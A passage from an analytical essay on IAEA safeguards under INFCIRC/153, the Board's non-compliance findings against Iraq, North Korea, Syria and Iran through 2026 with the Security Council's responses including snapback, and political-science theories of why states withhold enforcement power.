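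Other clauses limit them further. The state must approve each inspector, although repeated refusals go to the Board. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week's notice for most others, though some unannounced visits are allowed. The agreement also caps inspection time, for example at a sixth of one inspector's working year for a reactor. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it leaves out the mines, where the planners of 1946 had expected to find the first sign of cheating. A government may also remove material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

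Lawyers still disagree about whether the agency could look for material that a state had not declared. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, points out in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the drafters explicitly rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material the state reported. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the legal blog Arms Control Law, replies that a broad power to look for undeclared material breaks with what states and IAEA officials understood before 1991. Rockwood seems to me to have the better reading of the text, which refers to "all" material. But she concedes that for twenty years inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. They changed course after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

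### A diversion that inspectors should catch

The agreement aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. It gives no figures, so the agency set them later with expert advice. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspectors, explains that a significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The table gives the main quantities and detection times the agency adopted.

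| Material | Taken as enough for one bomb | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency based the times on how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Spent fuel allows more time because the country must first extract the plutonium from it.

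Suppose a country has declared a sealed store of 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium powder. Officials remove four cans, enough for one bomb, replace them with dummies of the same weight and leave the accounts unchanged. An auditor who read only the books would find the full 200 kg recorded. Inspectors on a monthly visit would first look for broken seals and check the camera recordings. If neither showed signs of the theft, the inspectors could still measure the radiation from a random sample of cans.

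If inspectors measure 20 of the 100 cans, they have about a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy, and measuring 50 raises it to 94 per cent. Measuring a fresh sample of 20 on each of three monthly visits would give them a 93 per cent chance, but by the third visit the plutonium could already be in a bomb. Plants that handle powders and liquids in bulk are harder to check. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the ordinary measurement error is 8 kg, enough for a bomb.

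The state then has a chance to explain the dummies. If it cannot, the case goes to the Director General and the Board, which has more discretion under INFCIRC/153 than under the Statute. Article XII of the Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board "may" report a state if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

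According to Fisher and Mayhew in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, the agency's staff mentioned compliance in their draft of the paragraph, but the reference was removed after intensive consultations with governments. Neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew think this may be an advantage, because cases differ so much. The wording also spares the agency from having to prove that a state is building a bomb, but it lets a majority of the Board delay a report for political reasons without clearly breaking a rule.

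### Special inspections

If the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may take inspectors beyond the agreed strategic points or to undeclared sites. The agency and the state must first consult, and any extra access needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to a panel of three arbitrators. In an urgent case, the Board can demand immediate access without waiting for the arbitrators.

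No state can veto the Board's demand for access, but inspectors still need the state to let them in, and the consultations warn it which site they suspect. If the state refuses, the agency may be unable to verify its material, which would give the Board grounds for a report. Before 1991 the agency did not look for secret plants by demanding access in this way.

### Who wanted the limits

West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets. West German engineers promoted putting instruments at a few strategic points so that fewer inspectors would need to walk around the plants. In a passage that Arms Control Law quotes, Fischer credits the delegations of Euratom, the European atomic community to which West Germany and Italy belonged, with limiting inspectors' access. Japan, which was outside Euratom, held out for equally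 favourable treatment.

These governments could bargain hard because the treaty would have meant much less without them. The agreement also forbids the agency to publish what it learns, apart from summaries that the states concerned approve. The agency can give details to the Board only as far as its work requires. This secrecy protects companies but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a government is cheating.

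The NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States could keep inspectors out. Industrial rivals without nuclear weapons complained that they alone would bear the cost of inspections and the risk of espionage. In 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to open civilian plants to inspectors, and the other three later made their own offers. Each state chose which plants to include, and none included its weapons programme.

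Governments on all sides wanted to be able to leave the NPT. Article X lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and its reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union took most of the wording from their 1963 test ban treaty. Italy and others also resisted a permanent commitment, so the NPT at first ran for 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995.

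A safeguards agreement under INFCIRC/153 lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A country could therefore build enrichment plants and stockpile plutonium lawfully, under inspection, and then give notice that it was leaving the treaty. The Security Council could treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace and order the country to stop, unless a permanent member vetoed the order. If the Council did not act, the inspectors would have to leave after three months, and a well-prepared country might need only a few more weeks to turn its plutonium into a bomb.

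## IAEA findings and the Security Council's response, 1991–2026

In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any country. The Board has since found five other countries non-compliant and has reported all six to the Security Council. The agency's founders let the Board judge violations by majority vote but left punishment to the Council, where it could be vetoed.

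| State | Finding | Referral | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | At once | Demanded full disclosure and access; sanctions were already in force |
| Romania | June 1992 | At once, for information | Nothing |
| North Korea | April 1993 | At once | Urged cooperation; no sanctions |
| North Korea | February 2003 | At once | Nothing until missile and nuclear tests in 2006 |
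| Libya | March 2004 | At once, for information | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Demands, then four rounds of sanctions by 2010 |
| Syria | June 2011 | At once | Nothing |
| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Held a meeting in October 2026; no new penalties by then |

Only Iran's referral in 2006 led fairly directly to new sanctions. The reports on Romania and Libya were not really accusations, because Romania's new government had told the agency about a small plutonium experiment carried out under the communist regime, and Libya had already agreed to give up its secret weapons programme.

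Findings are easier to obtain than penalties, partly because of the Board's voting rule. Article VI of the IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and a few other matters. Everything else, including a finding of non-compliance, needs a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, puts the requirement at two-thirds of all 35 members. That would be 24 votes, but the referral it describes passed with 23, and the Board found against Syria with 17.

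A majority of the Board can also decide not to make a finding of non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but made no such finding. South Korea was cooperating with the inspectors and was also an American ally.

### Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. They mainly used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel to make a single bomb, but the Gulf War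 interrupted this effort.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of April 1991, adopted under Chapter VII, made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA with UNSCOM's help. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy documents, take samples, fly their own helicopters and use photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

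Iraq resisted anyway. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with the magnets. That September, guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about bomb design. The inspectors left with the papers after the Council insisted on their release, while American forces were still in the region.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed the last highly enriched uranium from Iraq by February 1994. Iraq hid its production of biological weapons until 1995, and disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. American investigators who searched Iraq during the occupation concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended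 in 1991 and that no stockpiles of banned weapons remained. The inspections had therefore done better than most governments believed at the time, but UNSCOM could not prove that nothing was left.

The Iraqi government also had reason to doubt that cooperation would end the sanctions. The sanctions had no expiry date, so lifting them required a Council vote, which any permanent member could veto. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

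UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence and for many of its experts. From 1996 it intercepted Iraqi radio traffic, with American, British and Israeli help, to learn how the security services moved hidden material. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's network of remote cameras and listened to the Iraqi military without telling the commission.

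By then the inspections were over. UNSCOM had reported in December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Some of the targets belonged to the units that protected Saddam. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies and could now show that it was partly right. It never let UNSCOM return. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman trace much of Iraq's obstruction to fear that inspections would expose it in this way.

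The Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. France, Russia and China abstained. Iraq admitted the new inspectors only in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, and they left the following March, just before the invasion began.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. The mix of isotopes in the inspectors' samples instead suggested several operations, and so perhaps much more plutonium. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two concealed waste stores, whose contents might have resolved the discrepancy.

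In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and on 12 March it gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board made its finding and reported to the Council on 1 April. Six weeks later, with China and Pakistan abstaining, the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty.

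North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that made it much harder to work out how much plutonium it had produced. The Board then used one of the few penalties it could impose itself and cut off most technical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later but remained in the NPT.

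The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the plant before it reached a deal with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Under the deal, the special inspection would wait until much of the construction was complete, and it never took place.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. In February the Board voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report North Korea to the Council again. The Council discussed the case in April but took no action.

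Council members changed their minds when North Korea tested missiles in July 2006 and a nuclear device that October. They voted unanimously for sanctions after the nuclear test, and Russia and China supported every further round through 2017. Both vetoed a new round in 2022. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

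The IAEA did its job in 1993, when it concluded from traces of nuclear material that North Korea's declaration was probably false. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions more than three years after the agency's second referral, and by then North Korea had a nuclear weapon that it could use as leverage in negotiations.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The Iraqi case had shown that inspectors needed to look beyond declared material, and the North Korean case that a demand for a special inspection could start a crisis. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors more to read and more places to visit:

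- The state declares its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and certain exports.
- Inspectors can visit places on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there, to check that nothing is hidden.
- They can ask to visit other locations to resolve questions, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.
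- The state may protect commercial and security secrets during a visit, as long as the inspectors can still do their work.

Such visits are routine, so requesting one does not imply that the state has done anything wrong. This makes them easier to ask for and accept than special inspections. But the Protocol adds no new penalties, and violations go through the same Board to the same Council. Joining is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, but North Korea never did, and Iran has applied it only for limited periods.

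In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert, before the IAEA knew there was anything there to inspect. Syria cleared the site and put up a new structure. Inspectors went there once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. In 2011 the IAEA's Board concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor and voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral and opposed action in the Council, which did nothing, so the Israeli strike was the only real penalty.

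### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency soon established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years, but the Board avoided the word "non-compliance" for two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. Iran suspended enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily.

When Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, the three governments stopped waiting. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with Russia and China among the 12 that abstained, but left open when to refer it to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to three to report Iran, this time with Russian and Chinese support. Iran first responded by ceasing to apply the Protocol, which reduced inspection.

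The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and adopted four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. Russia and China weakened the drafts, then voted for all four. The resolutions exempted the power station Russia was building at Bushehr and never authorised force. This let both countries oppose an Iranian bomb while protecting most of their trade. Meanwhile, Iran expanded its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000. It began to negotiate seriously after the United States and the European Union added much heavier sanctions on its oil and banks. The UN measures gave those sanctions some legal and political justification.

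In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members and Germany. It agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for fifteen, and apply the Additional Protocol again. In return, Resolution 2231 ended the UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia would veto their return, so the resolution included a procedure known as snapback:

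1. Any government in the deal could tell the Council that another was seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.
4. If the Council adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

The veto thus worked in favour of sanctions, as it had with Iraq, because they would apply unless the Council voted otherwise. Russia could still vote to protect Iran, but blocking the sanctions required nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France. Snapback could restore only penalties that the Council had already adopted, and it had a time limit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the paragraph that would end the whole arrangement on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal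 adoption.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, held that a government that had left the deal could not do so, and the attempt failed.

### The finding of June 2025 and the loss of access

The second non-compliance finding concerned undeclared uranium, not those limits. Inspectors had found uranium traces at several places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had not explained them credibly. On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, that these failures amounted to non-compliance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the resolution the Board adopted that month, IAEA's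 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only refers to the finding made a year earlier.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. Israel had planned the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, but the sequence gave Iran the same grievance Iraq had in 1998. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July.

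Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, it would then be enough for about ten bombs. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but in June 2026 its Board noted that inspectors had been unable to verify the stockpile for nearly a year. FDD reports that nobody knows whether the material survived the strikes, and that Iran is not believed to have dug it out.

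Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran never carried out the agreement. Iran suspended it when UN sanctions returned later that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran declared the agreement terminated after another critical Board resolution in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

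### Sanctions restored on paper

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, with nine against, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) records nine votes against that too. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

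Russia and China do not accept that snapback took effect, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had no right to use its procedure. Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025) reports Iran's view that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and lost all legal effect. According to a United Nations transcript, China's delegate repeated the point in June 2026 and added that the Council had never agreed that the Europeans could invoke snapback.

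The text favours the Europeans. It let any participating state give the notice and did not require the Council to decide first whether the complaint was justified. It also cancelled the October expiry if the old sanctions had already returned. Acting on this reading, the UN Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, and the IAEA's Board asked its Director General to resume reporting to the Council under the revived resolutions.

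The restored sanctions on Iran are legally valid, but the UN bodies meant to oversee them are not working. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms sales, and the revived sanctions committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). But Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, found the committee paralysed a year after the sanctions were restored, and its members had never approved the proposed experts. On 17 September 2026 eleven Council members voted for an American resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel, which still had not been formed, but Russia and China vetoed it. The American delegate said the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners.

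Snapback prevented Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions. Both governments could still obstruct the administration of those sanctions, which required ordinary decisions by the Council and by a committee that works by consensus. They also control what their own companies sell to Iran. The Associated Press reports that France is considering a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments created for North Korea.

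### The referral of September 2026

The Board waited 15 months to report its 2025 finding, although the Statute required it to report. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four governments that sponsored the referral, lists five meetings at which the Board held off on reporting to give Iran more time. The June 2026 resolution, which passed by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, called the report "required" but treated its timing as the Board's to choose. The delay had a diplomatic purpose, but it also shows how much discretion a majority can read into a mandatory rule.

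Iran did not restore access in that time. The sponsors said it admitted no inspectors to any nuclear facility in the three months before September, although FDD says Iran still allows checks at Bushehr at Russia's insistence. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer the finding to the Security Council. It was the first referral of Iran since 2006 and of any country since Syria in 2011.

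Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Najafi (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, also accused the United States of violating a memorandum signed in Islamabad in June, three weeks after agreeing to it. Damage and continuing danger are serious obstacles to inspection, but they do not explain why Iran has supplied no account of its material. Nor do they affect the Board's original finding, which it made before the attacks began.

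The referral gave the Council little new information, because the Director General, Rafael Grossi, was already sending it his reports on Iran. IntelliNews notes that the resolution expressly supported a diplomatic settlement. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly debated the September veto on 1 October, as it has done after every veto since 2022. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto. The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked Iran for access without further delay, and that the referral was widely seen as symbolic.

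In 2006 Russia and China both voted to report Iran to the Security Council and then to impose sanctions on it. They could shape those sanctions, and Iran's main offence was concealment. By 2026 Russia had bought Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine and was itself under heavy Western sanctions, and one of the governments asking for pressure on Iran was at war with Iran.

### Proposals for automatic measures

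Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, has argued since then that the Council should decide on its response before it knows who the violator is. He proposed a standing resolution under Chapter VII. If the Board found a state in non-compliance and the state did not cooperate fully, inspectors would automatically gain wider rights of access to sites, documents and people. A state that still refused would have to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation, and would lose military supplies from abroad. He also wanted safeguards to continue on existing plants and material if a violator left the NPT, which would have prevented a state from ending them by withdrawing, as North Korea did.

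Goldschmidt's first measure is modest, since it adds inspection before punishment, and an innocent state could end it by cooperating. The Council has made general rules under Chapter VII before. In 2001 it ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists, and in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of their hands. Those resolutions dealt with a threat that all five permanent members shared. A standing rule on safeguards, which any of the five could veto, would affect states that some of them protect, and governments can guess fairly well which ones.

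An automatic penalty would also lead governments to lobby harder against a finding and put more political pressure on the agency's technical reports, because 18 votes on the Board could set off binding measures. The Board delayed its finding on Iran for two years when a referral was only a possibility, and it made none against South Korea. To limit this pressure, the rule could at first require only access for inspectors, so that a finding would place little burden on an honest state.

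Snapback is the only version of this idea that governments have tried in a nuclear case. They could agree on it because Iran received sanctions relief in exchange, Russia and China had already voted for the penalties, and it lasted only ten years. Any new deal with Iran could include a similar procedure, with the experts and the sanctions committee written into it so that they would not need new approval. Russia and China saw in 2025 that they could not stop the procedure once the Europeans had started it, and they will probably ask for a way to stop it next time.

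## Theories of why states withhold enforcement power

Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 and denied its effect ten years later. The United States similarly championed compulsory payment for UN peacekeeping, then gave it up in 1965. Political scientists explain such behaviour in several ways. Most start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states. Some stress rivalry between states, and others the difficulty of making promises that last. A few think that most treaties need little enforcement.

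### Fear of a rival's power

Realist scholars think that competition for power drives world politics. Mearsheimer (1994), one of the best known, starts from five assumptions in *The False Promise of International Institutions*: states have no ruler above them, all have some ability to attack, they can never be certain of one another's intentions, they want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they give every state reason to fear the others and to want more power.

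A government that fears a later war with a partner judges an agreement partly by who gains more from it, since the partner could use a larger gain in that war. It also worries about cheating, which is more dangerous in military matters than in trade because a cheat may win a decisive advantage before its victim can respond. In Mearsheimer's view, institutions that survive these fears mostly reflect the balance of power, and the strongest states shape them to keep or increase their share of power.

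Realist reasoning extends easily to an international army. Soldiers and weapons given to a common body would serve whoever came to control it, so a government that cannot rule out a future enemy gaining control would risk arming that enemy. A realist would therefore expect strong states to lend only forces they can recall, insist on a veto, and prefer coalitions they lead. UN practice since 1945 largely fits this expectation.

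Mearsheimer also lists nine requirements that members of a collective security system must meet, several of which the League of Nations failed to meet over Ethiopia. Members must be willing to oppose a friendly state, but France wanted Italy as an ally. They must share the burden, although each has reason to leave the fighting to others, as the British navy suspected France would. They must also respond quickly and automatically, which democracies resist because they want to debate each war before joining it. He adds that the theory requires governments to abhor war enough to renounce it, yet be willing to go to war promptly when another state is attacked.

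Realism less easily explains why Britain and the United States refused to create a League army they would have dominated. In a reply to Mearsheimer, Ruggie, another American political scientist, pointed out that American leaders after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as balance-of-power ones. They pursued these institutional aims in the UN, NATO and European unification, against steady opposition from realists at home.

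Mearsheimer also wrongly forecast that NATO was unlikely to expand significantly eastward, given Russia's deep opposition. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. A realist can answer that the United States wanted enlargement and was strong enough to get it. That may well be true, but a theory that can explain either outcome afterwards is not much use for predicting which treaties states will accept.

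### Bargains without an enforcer

War destroys lives and wealth, so bargaining theorists reason that there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational governments may not reach one. They may hide their strength or bluff about their willingness to fight. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, a commitment problem that also arose in the atomic talks.

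He compares the second situation to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone unless the town has a good sheriff. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

To illustrate what an international enforcer adds, suppose states A and B are dividing a territory worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. A has a 0.8 chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 0.3 if B does.

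- A can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.6.
- B can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from attacking first, so it needs at least 0.5.
- The two shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide.

No division is safe from attack, even though both states would be better off splitting the territory than fighting over it. If an enforcer reliably imposes a penalty of 0.1 on whichever state attacks, A needs only 0.5 and B only 0.4, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 will hold. Fearon shows that no peaceful division will hold without an enforcer when the advantage of striking first, here 0.8 − 0.3, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. A modest penalty can therefore be enough if it is certain and the enforcer can impose it on the stronger state.

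Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of striking first, they did not reason in quite this way. He thinks preventive war matters more. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong. The declining state may fear the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

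Disputes over strategic territory can lead to war for the same reason. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use any new advantage to demand more, and the two countries ended up in a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive wars, surprise attacks and conflicts like the Finnish one share the same mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in power means that states can't rely on promises made before it.

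An international force would shift power toward whichever government controlled it. That government would have an advantage in every later dispute, and other states could not hold it to its promises about how to use the force. Creating an enforcer to solve this commitment problem would require an agreement that itself needs enforcing. Schelling raised much the same problem when he asked who would command a world army.

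This reasoning suggests that states might create an enforcer in small steps, each of which transfers only a little power. Vannevar Bush tried to do this with his proposed stages for atomic control. It was hard with atomic weapons because even a few bombs gave a state so much power that there was no small step between having some and having none.

#### The more durable the deal, the harder the bargaining

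Before states can enforce an agreement they have to choose one, and they usually disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models bargaining and enforcement as two linked phases. Governments that care a lot about the future find it easier to keep a treaty, because the threat of losing later cooperation deters them from cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with the result for longer. States may therefore find it harder to agree on a set of rules when they expect those rules to be strong.

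Fearon's main example is the early Cold War arms race. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon argues that both governments saw a benefit in ending the race, but each waited for the other to give in first.

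The dispute in 1947 over contributions to a UN force looks similar, because the five powers were writing permanent rules about whose aircraft and ships would dominate it. The comparison is imperfect, since most of them expected the force to do little. Fearon also notes that the threat of exclusion can shorten such standoffs. When Britain held up talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form a free trade area without it. Nobody could threaten a permanent member of the Security Council this way, because its veto made its consent necessary.

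Drezner (2000) found that multilateral sanctions usually fail because of poor enforcement, not because governments cannot agree on them. Private firms evade the embargo, or governments that joined it resume trading. This is compatible with Fearon's argument, because embargoes are often meant to be temporary, so governments have less reason to hold out over the terms. Coalition partners can agree on sanctions fairly quickly and later find the loss of trade harder to accept than they expected.

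### The price of delegation

States delegate when they grant a body authority to act on their behalf. Their frequent delegation would be puzzling if they feared one another as much as realists suppose. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal 1998) argues that such bodies serve states' own purposes, particularly through centralisation and independence. Centralisation lets one staff do work that each government would otherwise organise for itself. Independence makes the results more believable. An IAEA finding that North Korea had lied about its plutonium carried more weight than the same claim from Washington would have.

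Governments also worry about the independence of international bodies. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins et al., 2006) compares states to an employer who hires a specialist. The specialist may do less work than promised or pursue other aims. Employers guard against this by writing detailed rules, demanding reports, choosing the managers, limiting the budget and keeping the right to take the job back.

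Any control that lets a government stop an international force from being misused also lets it stop the force from being used properly. A veto, for example, would have protected the Soviet Union in 1948 from just and unjust penalties alike. States therefore have to choose between an enforcer they can restrain and one that violators will fear, and they have nearly always chosen the one they can restrain.

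States also lose some authority over their own affairs when they delegate, which political scientists call a sovereignty cost. The loss is more serious in some areas than in others. A company that loses money because an international body allocated a radio frequency badly can appeal, but nobody can fully undo the mistake if the body sends troops into the wrong country. Delegation theorists would therefore expect states to delegate fact-finding before punishment, and control of trade before control of soldiers.

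The IAEA fits this pattern closely, since its Board is free to find violations but has little power to punish them. The US Congress followed the same pattern in 1945, when it accepted the UN Charter but kept a vote on supplying troops.

The theory's weak point is that sovereignty costs are hard to measure except by what states refuse to do. The French government accepted the European army in 1952, but France rejected it in 1954, so the expected loss of sovereignty does not by itself explain the rejection. In those two years, the Soviet threat had come to seem less urgent, and elections and party politics had changed who was making the decision.

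### Leading powers that bind themselves

The strongest state needs outside help least and usually has the most to lose from common rules. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why it may accept limits anyway. A country that has just won a major war has unusual power that will probably fade. It can use that power to dominate other states, withdraw from their affairs, or build institutions that bind itself as well as the others.

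When a leading state binds itself to rules, weaker states become less afraid that it will bully or abandon them, so they cooperate without constant pressure. The rules may also continue to serve the leader after its advantage has shrunk. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more easily because outsiders can watch their debates and judge whether their promises are sincere. His main example is the alliances and economic institutions that the United States built after 1945.

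If he is right, a leading power should accept limits only where it expects the rules to keep working in its favour. American policy towards the UN supports this. Baruch offered to give up the veto over atomic violations when the United States had a large majority in the commission. Washington later dropped compulsory payment for peacekeeping when it could no longer count on a large majority in the General Assembly.

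The Baruch Plan is also hard to reconcile with Ikenberry's theory, because it would eventually have required the United States to give up its atomic bombs, a large sacrifice for an orderly world. But the plan left this step until last, and the United States might never have reached it.

His theory also explains less about countries that were not in the lead, such as France, which kept proposing common forces because it feared Germany. States seem to want an international enforcer mainly when they feel vulnerable, and those with the means to create one mostly feel secure.

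### Whether treaties need punishment

Some scholars dispute the starting point of this discussion. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their promises and seldom break the rest on purpose. Abram Chayes was familiar with a failed penalty, having been the State Department's legal adviser in the early 1960s, when the United States was trying to make the Soviet Union pay for peacekeeping.

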